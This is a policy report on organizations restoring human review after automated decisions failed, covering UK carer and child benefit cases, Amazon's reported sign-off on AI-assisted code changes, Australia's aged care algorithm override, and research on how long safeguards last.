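Tens of thousands of carers received unexpected repayment demands, according to the Centre for Care's *Accountability and action at last for unpaid carers with Carer's Allowance overpayments* (2026). The government commissioned Liz Sayce to review the problem independently and published her *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* in November 2025. Sayce (2025) called the problem persistent and "repeatedly reported". The Centre for Care says she concluded that systemic problems, not carers' dishonesty,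 were the main cause.

Faster review would not have fixed one of those problems, DWP's faulty guidance to its staff on averaging irregular earnings. Suppose the limit is £200 a week, and a carer earns £140 and £240 in alternate weeks. If DWP judges each week separately, the carer breaks the limit 26 times a year and owes about £2,250. Averaged, the earnings are £190 a week and the carer owes nothing. Unlike many people with false Robodebt debts, this carer claims every week, so averaging only evens out the high and low weeks.

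An employee who opened the alert promptly but applied the wrong guidance would still have produced an incorrect debt, though a smaller one. DWP is now reassessing debts from April 10, 2015, to September 2, 2025. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from the Minister for Social Security and Disability* (2026), a summary of a letter to parliament, puts the cost at £75 million over three years for more than 200,000 cases. About 25,000 carers may benefit. If each had only one case, about one in eight cases would change, which suggests that most of the debts were real even though DWP had let them grow.

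The government accepted 38 of Sayce's 40 recommendations at least in part. By April 13, 2026, it had made about half of the changes, according to a ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Independent Review of Carer’s Allowance Overpayments* (2026). In the government's announcement, *Government to accept key recommendations of Sayce review on Carer’s Allowance*, Sayce welcomed DWP's work on the backlog and said people should no longer suddenly face debts going back years.

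The £75 million, however, is for correcting old debts. DWP needs enough staff to open each alert soon after it arrives if new debts are to stay small, and it will need them for as long as the benefit exists. The age of unopened alerts would be a better measure of whether the reform is working than the number of refunds.

### Amazon and the senior engineers

Few private companies announce that they have put people back in charge of an automated task. Amazon may have done so in March 2026, but the company denies it.

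Amazon's shopping site and app had suffered outages early that month, one lasting almost six hours, according to Heise's *AI coding tools caused outages at Amazon*. The Financial Times then obtained a briefing note for a meeting of the company's engineers. Ars Technica carried the story in *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), which quotes the note as describing a "trend of incidents" and listing "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The note also mentioned new uses of AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established".

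The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported that junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon would need a senior engineer's approval for any code change made with AI help. Amazon's engineers had always reviewed each other's code, so the reported change was to require a more experienced reviewer for this work.

Amazon, however, said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI. In that incident, it said, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Fortune (2026) reported this account, along with Amazon's statements that the meeting was a routine weekly review and that it had not introduced new approval requirements. The Financial Times, which had seen two versions of the internal document, reported that the reference to AI was deleted before the meeting.

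The briefing note and the company's statement could both be accurate about the code, because code that an engineer writes on an AI agent's advice is "AI-assisted" but not AI-written. They cannot both be right about the approvals, unless managers announced a rule that never took effect or that the company does not count as new.

Even if the rule exists, it is only partly a reversal. There is no good evidence that Amazon had cut human review beforehand, though a longer queue of AI-assisted changes could have left reviewers less time for each. A senior engineer's approval would not necessarily have prevented the incident Amazon described, because the reviewer would have had to know that the wiki was out of date.

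### How fast they reversed, and who could see it

The table compares the time each organization took to restore a check, or to stop the practice that had replaced it.

| Episode | Review cut | Check restored or practice stopped | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan fraud findings | October 2013 | August 2015 | 22 months |
| Robodebt averaging | July 2015 | November 2019 | 52 months |
| US disaster loans | Spring 2020 | August 2020 | About 4 months |
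| British child benefit | August 2025 | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Amazon code changes | Unclear | March 2026, according to press reports | Days after the outages |

Amazon would be the fastest, but this has more to do with the kind of harm than with private ownership. When a shop's checkout fails, the shop loses sales and knows within minutes. HMRC lost no money from its mistake at first and learned of it from the people who phoned. Carers often learned of the problem only when they received a demand for repayment. A company that wrongly rejects job applicants could take as long as any benefits agency to notice, because the applicants seldom find out why they were rejected.

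Cost also matters. HMRC already held the PAYE records, so it did not have to ask employers for them, as Robodebt's officials would have.

Outsiders can see much more of the public cases, although HMRC took months to give an accurate picture. Marks wrote in November 2025 that HMRC had left out the PAYE check "to streamline the process" (Dunton, 2025, *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*). He gave much the same reason at the January hearing. The auditors' report in June included the shortage of experienced staff, which HMRC later called the key driver.

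The early numbers were also wrong. In January, Marks told the committee that 17,048 claimants, or 71%, were eligible and that HMRC had so far confirmed about 5% as non-compliant. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, said this was a lot of pain to go through for 5%. By March, HMRC had found recording errors, cut the number of eligible claimants to 13,700 and put the number ineligible at 9,600, according to Beyond the Vote (2026). It also raised its count of Northern Ireland cases from 346 to about 800.

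Parliament and the auditors could press HMRC until the figures improved. The National Audit Office eventually published weekly counts of enquiries and calls during the rollout, which revealed that suspensions peaked after HMRC knew something was wrong. Nobody has comparable access to Amazon, so its critics rely on leaked documents. The company denies having introduced the approvals, so it has no reason to report how many changes senior engineers review or how often they reject one.

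This also makes companies look faster to restore checks than they may be. The Amazon story came out because the outages were public and someone leaked a briefing note. The table would not include a firm that cut human review, harmed people without the public noticing and never restored the check.

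## Australian aged care: the override removed in 2025 and the effort to restore it

Since November 1, 2025, an algorithm has set how much government-funded home care each newly assessed older Australian receives. A trained assessor still interviews the person, but neither the assessor nor the official who approves the result may choose a different level of ongoing home support. The Senate, a parliamentary committee and the Commonwealth Ombudsman have all supported restoring that power, but thirteen months after the change, nobody has regained it. HMRC, by comparison, restored its dropped check within about three months.

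### From an assessor's answers to a funding level

The Integrated Assessment Tool combines a long questionnaire with an algorithm. It dates from July 2024, according to SBS News' *'Damning admission'* (2026). The assessor records the person's health, mobility and circumstances, and may use up to 11 established clinical tests, such as tests of memory or continence. Weisenberger (2026), in *algorithms make a decision where no human is accountable*, reports that one in four people are assessed by phone and never meet their assessor.

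The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) described the calculation in talking points that it later released under freedom of information law. The algorithm first works out what the person can do, then how well existing help meets their needs. Finally, it accounts for "compounding factors", which make someone's situation more complicated than that of others with similar abilities and help. The result is one of eight levels of Support at Home (the home care programme that began on November 1, 2025), a place in a separate home support programme, or no ongoing help. Another algorithm assigns a priority, which affects how long the person waits for funding.

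The department insists that none of this is artificial intelligence, and the ANAO's *Aged care single assessment system* also calls it a "rules-based algorithm". But the published rules set out only the first two steps and left out the regression equations behind the third, which are formulas that weight each factor based on past data. An applicant who had the rules and a copy of the assessor's answers still could not have recalculated the level.

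### What assessors could still change

In a May 2025 guide, the department told assessors they could accept or adjust the tool's results and encouraged them to consider the older person's goals. The software had buttons for overriding a result, according to the aged care news site HelloCare (2025).

The department withdrew most of this power in a new edition of the assessment manual, published on October 31, 2025, the day before Support at Home began. Assessors could still override the tool to recommend residential care or short-term help, such as end-of-life care, but not to move someone from level 3 to level 4 of ongoing home support.

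Aged care minister Sam Rae said in March 2026 that talk of a removed override rested on a "misunderstanding" (HelloCare, 2026). He is right in the narrow sense that Support at Home never operated with an override of its funding levels. But the department had promised assessors one, and officials evidently saw the change as a removal, since one of the questions they prepared for in October 2025 began "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement".

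The buttons stayed in the software, which prompted assessors for a reason whenever they used them. The department planned to monitor their use and speak to any assessment organization that went beyond the new guidance, taking what it called a "supportive and educational approach".

The powers assessors still have could push people towards residential care. An assessor who thinks someone needs more help at home than the tool allows cannot provide it, but can recommend a move into residential care. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) warns that people are entering residential care and hospital too early, which could put unsustainable pressure on the aged care budget. It attributes the early entry to the tool together with co-payments, higher prices for services and too much reliance on hardship applications. No figures show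 how often assessors have recommended residential care because the home care level was too low.

### A decision made before the guide

Officials told a Senate inquiry that the decision to end the override came in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, which the government delivered in May 2024, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. If the officials were right, the department was still telling assessors in its guide that they could adjust results a year after the government had decided they could not. The guide's writers may not have known about the decision, or may have been describing the older home care programmes.

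The released emails cover only the last few weeks. On October 14, 2025, officials circulated "dot points on override", marked as highly important. The officials noted that the law required delegates, the staff who formally approve each assessment, to choose funding levels by the criteria in the Aged Care Rules. On the evening of Sunday, October 19, an official reviewed examples of difficult cases and wrote that some draft instructions "still run into the authority issue". This probably means nobody had the legal authority to depart from the tool's result. The department blacked out the legal advice and most of the discussion, so the emails do not show whether anyone proposed changing the rules instead.

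The same official mentioned recommendation 17.1 of the Robodebt Royal Commission, which concerns a legal framework for automated decisions. The official thought independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". The department did not publish information about the classification algorithm until October 6, 2026, almost a year later.

So the officials had Robodebt in mind and concluded from it that they had to follow the law exactly. The aged care software let assessors override its results, but the law did not, and the department told them to stop. This instruction was lawful, but it left assessors unable to correct results they thought were wrong. The jobseeker cancellations had the opposite problem, because the software kept officers from using a discretion that the law gave them.

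Officials told Senate hearings that they had not consulted providers or advocates before removing the override, according to another HelloCare (2026) report. In June, HelloCare (2026) reported that Lynda Henderson, a consultant who served on the working group that helped design the tool, had called the finished system a fundamental betrayal of what the group intended.

According to an online petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, released emails show that the department warned Rae three days before the launch that assessors would be unable to override the tool. That would have left him little time to change the rules, though he could have delayed the launch.

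### Why an appeal leads back to the tool

Someone who disagrees with a funding level has 28 days to ask the department to review it. The reviewer must follow the same rules as the delegate, and the department interprets these rules in the talking points as allowing only the ongoing level the tool produces. A reviewer can therefore check the answers, correct them and run the tool again, but cannot substitute their own judgement of what the person needs.

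In a hypothetical case, an assessor records that a widower can dress himself, and the tool puts him at level 3. He appeals because dressing takes him an hour and leaves him exhausted. If the reviewer concludes that the assessor should have recorded a need for help, correcting that answer may move him to level 4. If all the answers are accurate, the reviewer has to confirm level 3, even if they believe it leaves him unsafe.

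The delegate's approval is close to nominal review for the same reason. The delegate can notice a mistake in the answers and, from the start, could ask for a correction within 42 days of a decision. But the delegate could not reject a level that followed from accurate answers.

Rae defends the system by arguing that people still do the work that matters. He says assessors spend "many hours" gathering information, and that the automated part only applies the rules equally to everyone. This describes the first stage fairly, and the information gathering makes the system very different from Robodebt, in which officers often had no information beyond a tax record. But aged care assessors cannot act on information that does not fit the questionnaire.

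The arrangement also makes it hard to hold anyone responsible for a bad result. According to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*, when complaints reached the national press, the department pointed to the answers assessors had entered. The assessors could reply that they were not allowed to correct the outcome. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* uses the term "agency laundering" for distancing oneself from such decisions by attributing them to an algorithm.

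### 989 requests for review

The most widely quoted evidence of harm is the number of appeals. People made 989 requests for review in the first five months, according to the opposition MP David Batt's *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25. The monthly rate rose about fourteenfold, from 14 to 198.

The department completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. At that pace, it would have completed about 83,000 in five months, so roughly 1.2% of people asked for a review, up from less than 0.1%. Some of the increase is probably unrelated to the override, because Support at Home also brought new levels and charges, which gave people more to dispute. But many older people who received too little help will not have appealed, perhaps because they were too ill or had learned that the reviewer could only run the tool again.

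Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* gives the outcomes of the 606 requests the department had finalised by early June 2026.

| Outcome | Requests | Share of the 606 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision changed or set aside | 132 | 22% |
| Decision confirmed | 92 | 15% |
| Request withdrawn | 215 | 35% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Not accounted for | 65 | 11% |

Of the decisions the department either confirmed or changed, it changed 59%. This high rate does not measure how often the tool is wrong, because people appeal when they have reason to think something went wrong. Since a reviewer cannot overrule the formula, most of the changes presumably came from correcting the answers. They are therefore better evidence of assessors' mistakes, or of changes in people's health since the interview, than of a fault in the algorithm. The appeals least able to succeed were those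 where the answers were right but the level was too low, and these are the cases an override would help.

Individual stories have similar limits. John Wilson's case, reported by SBS News, shows a delay that an override of his priority might have shortened, but not that the tool had scored him wrongly. In January his daughter wrote to Rae that ten months could be a lifetime for a man of his age. Wilson and his wife used their part-pension to install a ramp and rent a fall monitor, which left them $2,000 out of pocket. He died in late April, aged about 92, three weeks before his funding came through.

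The petition's organizer has a partner with a brain tumour. After a reassessment, the partner went from level 3 of four under the old programme to level 3 of eight, and can no longer afford physiotherapy. The petition also cites the television programme Four Corners' finding that more than 4,800 people died in 2024–25 while waiting for care they had already qualified for. Those deaths came before the override ended, so the change cannot have caused them. Waiting times were already long, with about 113,150 people waiting an average of 53.5 days for an assessment in October 2025, according to the ANAO.

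Nobody has measured how often the tool gets the level wrong. The Ombudsman's investigation did not test whether the tool's clinical results were correct or how often people received an incorrect outcome, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The department could find out fairly cheaply by asking two experienced assessors to choose a level independently for each of a few hundred people, without seeing the tool's result, and then comparing all three. Using two assessors matters because they will sometimes disagree, and the tool cannot match both when they do.

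### Consistency and a limited budget

That disagreement is central to the department's case. Aged care funding is limited, and the department wants people with similar needs to receive the same amount wherever they live and whoever assesses them. An override could make funding unequal if some assessors used it often and others rarely.

Restoring the override could also cost a lot. If, for example, assessors raised the level of 10% of 200,000 people a year, at an extra $5,000 each, the government would have to find another $100 million a year or make other people wait longer. Rae denies that the design was meant to save money. In the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026), he said the aim was better outcomes and that aged care spending had risen by more than 40% since Labor took office.

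But if the formula gives level 4 to a group of people who all need level 5, it treats them consistently and underfunds them all. Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* raises the possibility that the algorithm systematically sets funding lower than experts would, and points out that no studies show how well its assessments predict the services people need. It also argues that errors in the 11 clinical tests compound when the tool combines them. That is less certain, since errors in separate tests can also cancel out.

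The department's main evidence for the tool is a three-month trial that began in April 2023, in which assessors completed 22,002 assessments. The consulting firm Taylor Fry reviewed the data in a report that is among the released documents. The firm mainly considered whether the data could support a classification system working alongside human funding decisions in 2024–25. It thought it prudent to run such a system for a time before letting it determine funding. It did not examine whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker.

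Taylor Fry also found gaps in the data. Fewer than 3% of participants, or at most about 660 people, took the tests for incontinence or depression, probably because most did not meet the criteria. Assessors seldom used the memory tests, including one designed for Indigenous Australians, in the first half of the trial. The department later told assessors they could not override the result for a First Nations person but should consider culturally appropriate tests. That advice helps only if the formula handles those test results well.

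The department says it has since used more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 to adjust the algorithm. The Ombudsman objected that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The department's secretary confirmed to the Senate that nobody had trialled the final algorithm before launch.

An override would have provided some of the missing evidence. The software would have recorded the reason each time an assessor rejected a level, and a cluster of similar reasons could have revealed a fault. The department could also have compared override rates between organizations to find which organizations were too generous.

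### Exceptions and corrections in June 2026

By February 2026 the complaints had reached parliament, where the independent MP Monique Ryan asked Rae whether his reforms were "just 'robo aged care'" (Egan, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*, 2026). The Ombudsman opened an investigation in April. At first it covered complaints about the tool but not the algorithm itself, according to HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026). MND Australia, a charity for people with motor neurone disease, called for a wider inquiry in *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026). The Australian Human Rights Commission described human oversight as essential in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026).

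Motor neurone disease can destroy a person's ability to move, swallow and breathe within a few years, and the tool had repeatedly underestimated how urgently patients needed help. On June 3 the government announced a priority pathway for them. The next day Rae said he was not satisfied with how the tool set priorities and had asked the department to review it within three months.

The pathway should help these patients, but it changes a rule without giving any reviewer more power. People with other diseases that progress as fast still depend on the formula until the government makes an exception for them too. An assessor who could override the formula could have moved them up the queue on the day of the interview.

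That month the department also let delegates return a completed assessment to the assessor. It described this to The Weekly SOURCE (2026) as a "procedural refinement". The change slightly widens human review, because delegates can now question an assessment before approving it. But the assessor can change only the answers, and the algorithm then recalculates the level.

Removing the override could encourage assessors to enter whatever answers produce the level they think is right. The person might get suitable care, but the department would lose an accurate record of their condition, which it uses to adjust the algorithm. An open override with a stated reason would distort the data less.

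### The Senate's bill and the minister's promise

Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokesperson on aged care, introduced a bill to let qualified assessors change the tool's result when, in their clinical judgement, it is wrong. Under the bill, decision notices would have to explain how the department used the tool, and anyone assessed since November 1, 2025, could ask for a reassessment if they believed the tool's result was wrong.

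Giving people the right to a reassessment would require staff. At 200,000 assessments a year, about 217,000 people would have qualified by the end of November 2026. If one in twenty of them asked for a reassessment, assessors would have nearly 11,000 extra interviews to do.

*Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026), published on July 2, reports that the Senate passed the bill with Labor opposed. The petition accuses the government of blocking the bill in the House of Representatives. Also on July 2, Rae promised a different solution. If an assessment organization believed on clinical grounds that the tool did not meet someone's needs, it could refer the case to the "system governor", a role the Aged Care Act gives to the head of the department.

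The Older Persons Advocacy Network, which helps older people with complaints, called this "a sensible approach" but wanted independent advocates involved and clearer rules on appeals. The opposition argued that only legislation could guarantee human review.

### Two reports in late 2026

In his report, published on October 26, the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably and had not adequately explained how answers produced results. He wrote that the tool was a "technological black box" without more transparency. According to EconoTimes, he welcomed the information published on October 6 but could not yet tell whether it would let independent specialists recalculate a person's result.

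He also found that the department had not complied with recommendations 17.1 and 17.2 of the Robodebt Royal Commission. That is a strict reading, since the commission had only asked the government to consider a legal framework and an audit body. But the department could have published its formulas or arranged an audit without waiting for either. Two months before the override ended, the Commonwealth Ombudsman had also urged agencies in *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) to be willing to check automated decisions.

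His main recommendation was a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision when the tool's result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department "noted" this without committing to act, and pointed to its plan for a narrower route for complex cases, which it expects to open in January 2027 for exceptional circumstances. The government has also announced an independent review of how the tool sets funding levels and priorities, and plans to publish the results in the first half of 2027.

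In November, a parliamentary committee went further and recommended in a report that clinicians be able to override the algorithms, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) describes the report as an interim one from a Senate committee that wants the law changed immediately. The committee linked the tool's scoring to severe delays in care. Its support for an override is unsurprising, since the Senate had already passed a bill to create one.

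### An override compared with escalation

The proposals differ in who could depart from the tool's result and on what grounds.

| Arrangement | Who could act | When | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return for correction | Delegate, by sending the assessment back | The delegate questions the assessment | In use since June |
| Escalation | Head of the department, after a referral | Exceptional circumstances | Due in January 2027 |
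| Ombudsman's proposal | Delegate | Result clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests | Noted by the department |
| Senate bill | Qualified assessor | Clinical judgement says the result is wrong | Passed by the Senate only |

Under the Senate bill, the assessor who conducted the interview could use the override immediately, with little extra work, but assessors might differ in how readily they used it. The Ombudsman's proposal reduces that risk by giving the decision to a delegate, who would see many assessors' cases but would usually not have met the person being assessed.

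Escalation would be the most consistent option, because one office would decide every referred case, but also the slowest. The department that manages the budget would also decide who counts as exceptional. If organizations referred 2% of 200,000 assessments and each referral took two hours, four or five full-time officers could handle them. At 10%, the department would need about 22. An understaffed office could keep up by accepting fewer cases as exceptional, without changing its published rules.

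It is also unclear what the head of the department will be able to do. Brown, in *Labor backs down on irreversible age care algorithm*, reported that humans would be allowed to overrule the tool, which would restore an override for a small group. Liao writes that the algorithm will still make the final decision on funding, in which case a referral would lead to another run of the tool, as an appeal does now. If the department publishes the number of referrals that end in a higher level than the tool assigned, it would show which account is right.

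### Computer-generated disability budgets

The government also plans to have a computer generate support budgets in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for services for Australians with disabilities. This will further test whether the lesson of Robodebt is being applied in new programmes, and the incentives are less favourable than in aged care.

Rae could deny that the aged care tool was meant to save money, but the government has announced savings from the disability scheme. In its May 2026 budget it forecast savings of $37.8 billion over four years, and a bill that largely kept the cuts was expected to pass the Senate in August, according to SBS News' *NDIS reforms set to become law* (2026). An official who raised someone's computed budget would reduce those savings, which gives the government a reason to withhold the power to do so.

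The aged care case suggests checking the binding rules before the first budgets go out, because a staff guide can describe a power that officials do not legally have. The rules determine whether an official can replace the computed amount, and whether someone who hears an appeal can set a different amount or only order another assessment.

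## Research on how long organizations keep safeguards after a failure

Most of the reversals described so far are less than ten years old. Researchers have followed other organizations for longer, though few of these studies covered automated decisions. The research gives reasons to expect a safeguard to weaken after a few years and explains why some survive.

### Why a restored safeguard might fade

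One argument for why reversals fade is that public attention declines. A minister who promises human review during a scandal can expect questions about it that year, but probably not five years later. By then journalists are covering other stories, and the officials who handled the scandal may have changed jobs.

Meanwhile, the cost of review appears in every month's accounts, while its benefit consists of mistakes that did not happen, which no budget records.

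Errors also become rarer if the review works, so it begins to look unnecessary, and if it fails, the people harmed may not know that anything went wrong. Suppose an agency has a 10% chance of a scandal each year without reviewers and a 2% chance with them. Its chance of five scandal-free years would be 59% without reviewers and 90% with them, so five such years are weak evidence about whether the reviewers are needed.

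A manager who has to find savings then compares the known cost of human review with a harm that nobody has reported lately, and automating more of the decisions looks reasonable. The organization may have to pay for a mistake years after that manager has left, as happened in Michigan.

Each step is plausible, but the argument also depends on someone being free to cut the review once the pressure eases. A statute, a court order or an organized group may prevent such cuts. Some later cuts are also harmless, because better data can make a check unnecessary.

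### Downs and the issue-attention cycle

The best-known account of declining attention is a 1972 essay on environmental policy by the American economist Anthony Downs. The blog post *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reprints a long extract. Downs thought that public interest in a domestic problem usually passes through five stages. In the first, the problem is serious but worries only some experts and interest groups. In the second, a dramatic event alarms the public, and people become confident that the government can solve the problem quickly. In the third, they learn how much a solution would cost and that many people benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. In the fourth, interest declines as people get discouraged, feel threatened or grow bored, and another issue takes over. In the fifth, the problem attracts attention only occasionally.

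Downs expected only some problems to follow this course. The most likely ones hurt a minority, usually less than 15% of the population, result from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and are not exciting in themselves. False welfare debts fit this description well. Few voters receive one, cheap administration saves taxpayers money, and people soon lose interest in the details of income averaging. Fraud in pandemic loans fits less well, because all taxpayers shared the loss.

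Downs also wrote that the agencies, programmes and policies a government creates while interest is high almost always outlast that interest, and often have some effect. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, created for the War on Poverty of the 1960s, which still existed when he was writing. Congress replaced it with another agency a few years later, in 1975, and abolished that one in 1981, though some of its programmes, such as Head Start for young children, outlived both.

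*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested Downs's account on 2,071 changes to the structure of the US federal government between 1933 and mid-1982. The study counted each time the government created, abolished or replaced an organization. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In five areas, including defence and welfare, changes were on average 66% more frequent after the peak than before it. Welfare had about one change a year before its peak in the 1960s and two a year afterwards. Housing, which peaked in the 1940s, returned to roughly its pre-peak rate.

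These figures support Downs's view that government does not simply forget a problem. But Peters and Hogwood count both creating and abolishing an agency as activity, so more activity does not necessarily mean more protection. They also point out that a policy can change while the organization stays the same, so their data would miss a cut in human review made without reorganizing.

### Drug companies after a serious error

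Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler drew on two NASA space shuttle accidents, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, to develop a theory of why an organization that has learned to be careful becomes less careful again. In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015), they tested the theory on all the companies that introduced drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 1997 and 2004.

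Of these 146 companies, 48 had a serious drug error during the period, according to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016). Such an error can lead to the withdrawal of a drug, the FDA's refusal to approve a new one, or a new boxed warning on a label. The researchers measured attention to innovation by patent applications, and attention to safety by drug testing and scientific articles connected to new clinical trials. After a serious error, companies applied for significantly fewer patents and did more testing and publishing, but this extra caution declined over time.

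The researchers argue that safety competes with other goals for limited attention, so companies shift their focus back and forth. Polidoro said nothing in the sample supported the idea that a company can be equally good at safety and its other goals. Staff turnover, reorganization, new executives and pressure from investors can all make a company forget what it learned from a failure. In *Never Again… Until Next Time*, Polidoro names complacency as the most common cause. According to *After catastrophic failure, why don’t some organizations learn?* in Becker's Hospital Review, early success in preventing a repeat also produces a false sense of security.

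The study has an advantage over most research on scandals because it includes the 98 companies that had no serious error. But its measures are indirect. A company that has just lost a drug may apply for fewer patents because it has less money, and it may run more trials because the regulator wants them. The companies needed FDA approval for their new drugs throughout the period, so probably only their effort beyond the legal minimum faded. An agency could similarly keep its rule on human review but give reviewers less time.

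Liu and Triantis simulated the theory in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors*. In their model, attention rises after an error and then decays exponentially. If no further error occurs, a share e^(−t/T) remains after time t, where T sets the speed of forgetting. With a T of two years, 61% of the attention remains after one year, 37% after two and 8% after five. Knowledge about safety follows attention after a delay, and the chance of another error rises as knowledge falls, so an organization can look safe for some time after it has stopped paying attention.

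Liu and Triantis used no new data, so the decay they describe is an assumption. They also cite a 2010 study by Madsen and Desai, which found that organizations lose knowledge gained from failures more slowly than knowledge gained from successes. If that holds for public agencies, a safeguard adopted after a scandal should outlast one adopted because a pilot went well.

An organization can also focus too narrowly on the kind of failure it has just had. *Driven to Distraction* hypothesizes that failures caused by human error attract so much attention that organizations later have fewer of them but more failures of other kinds. An agency preoccupied with false accusations might similarly overlook payments to ineligible people. Michigan's losses in 2020 are consistent with this, but the surge in claims alone could explain them.

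### Reforms that outlast public interest

In his 2008 book *Reforms at Risk*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik compared American reforms that lasted with others that Congress later eroded or undid. All were meant to benefit the general public at the expense of organized groups. He concluded that passing a law does little to make a reform last, and that a reform lasts if it changes who has the power to undo it and gives people reasons to defend it.

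Airline deregulation lasted. Congress abolished the board that had controlled fares and routes, which left the airlines no regulator to return to, and they reorganized their business around competition. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks in exchange for lower rates, but Congress could still grant new ones. No organized group had much to gain from a simple tax code, and the tax breaks gradually came back.

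Patashnik's cases did not involve automated decisions, but they suggest what might keep human review in place. A statute helps if someone checks that the agency obeys it. Michigan began making fraud findings automatically even though the law already required human examiners, and Australia's employment department overlooked a new discretionary power for more than two years. The closest equivalent to abolishing the airline board would be removing the software function that issues penalties, so that a later manager could not turn it back on by changing a setting.

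Courts can enforce a safeguard after politicians lose interest, because a lawsuit does not depend on news coverage. But someone has to discover the violation and pay for a lawyer, and a ruling covers only the practice in dispute. The *Amato* orders ended debts based solely on averaged income but left Services Australia free to reduce human review elsewhere.

Human review is harder to cut when permanent staff do it, because they have expertise, careers and sometimes a union. Temporary staff hired to clear a backlog leave when it is gone. An agency that funds review from a one-off budget after a scandal therefore protects it less than one that creates permanent posts.

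The main weakness of most of the reversals is that the people they benefit are not well organized. Many people claim unemployment benefit for only a few months, and few of them expect to be falsely accused of fraud. Legal aid groups and welfare advocates speak for them, usually with little money. Older Australians have better-organized defenders, but even those defenders have not got the override in aged care restored. Review that prevents wrongful approvals benefits taxpayers in general, and auditors are its main defenders.

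Contractors that sell automation, agencies that want shorter queues, and applicants who want quick decisions also have an interest in less review. When a reversal makes honest people wait for months, it creates opponents, as the Dutch repair did when parents had to queue for compensation. Organizations may therefore keep fast review longer than thorough review that leaves a backlog.

### What happens to cancelled systems

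Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, looked for automated government systems that agencies had paused or cancelled. They consulted experts and searched press reports and official documents, mainly in 2020, and found 61 cases in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand, including 33 in North America. They also studied 12 systems in detail, including those in Michigan and Australia, and interviewed 23 people.

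| Factor in the decision to pause or cancel | Systems | Share of the 61 |
|---|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 | 51% |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 | 43% |
| Critical media investigation | 24 | 39% |
| Legal action | 19 | 31% |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 | 21% |
| Critical government review | 12 | 20% |
| Political intervention | 8 | 13% |
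| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 | 10% |
| Other | 5 | 8% |
| Company withdrew the system | 3 | 5% |

The numbers add up to more than 61 because most systems had several factors against them. Agencies were already using 31 of the systems before ending them. Of these, 18 ended because of a government review or legal challenge, and 17 had received investigative or critical press coverage. Redden and colleagues counted ten court challenges overall, eight of which succeeded.

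These results fit the view that outside pressure starts reversals, but they cannot show how long reversals last, because the survey does not cover what happened after a cancellation. Another 18 entries are pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, many on facial recognition, and most of the 18 probably returned no work to human reviewers. An entry can also cover only part of a system. Michigan is listed because it stopped automatic fraud findings in 2015, but it kept using MiDAS for other work until 2026.

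*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) traced 40 campaigns against algorithms that critics considered harmful. In 24 of them, the owner had abandoned the algorithm in at least one place. Most had done so by choice, and relatively few explained why. Public criticism could work quickly, as when Oregon's human services department decided to halt a child welfare tool two weeks after the Associated Press reported on it. Court and regulatory action took much longer, often several years. In Idaho, lawyers for people receiving home care spent 2,000 hours and over $40,000 on expert advice before they secured a settlement.

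By Patashnik's reasoning, the slower route may produce the more durable result, since an agency that stopped voluntarily is free to resume. Johnson and colleagues did not test this, but they use "reincarnation" for abandoned technology that reappears in a product elsewhere. They also found that most owners never reconsidered the decisions an abandoned algorithm had already made. Britain's exam boards were an exception. After protests, they replaced grades that an algorithm had assigned with grades based on teachers' assessments.

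Johnson and colleagues distinguish abandoning a system from repairing it. An agency that keeps its algorithm and adds reviewers has only repaired it, so their definition of success excludes many of the changes most relevant to this report.

Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, found that organizations often abandon systems for reasons other than ethics. They drew on about 160 publications, a database of AI incidents and a survey of practitioners, and sorted the reasons into six categories: ethical concerns, feedback from those affected, technical difficulties, organizational priorities, lack of resources, and legal concerns. The reason affects how long a reversal lasts, because an agency that gave up automation only because it cost too much has no reason to hold back when a cheaper system becomes available.

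### Whether wider review improves decisions

How long an agency keeps reviewers matters little if they do not improve decisions. Suppose a system gets a share π of its results wrong, and reviewers correct a share c of those errors but wrongly change a share w of the correct results. Review then reduces total errors only if πc > (1 − π)w.

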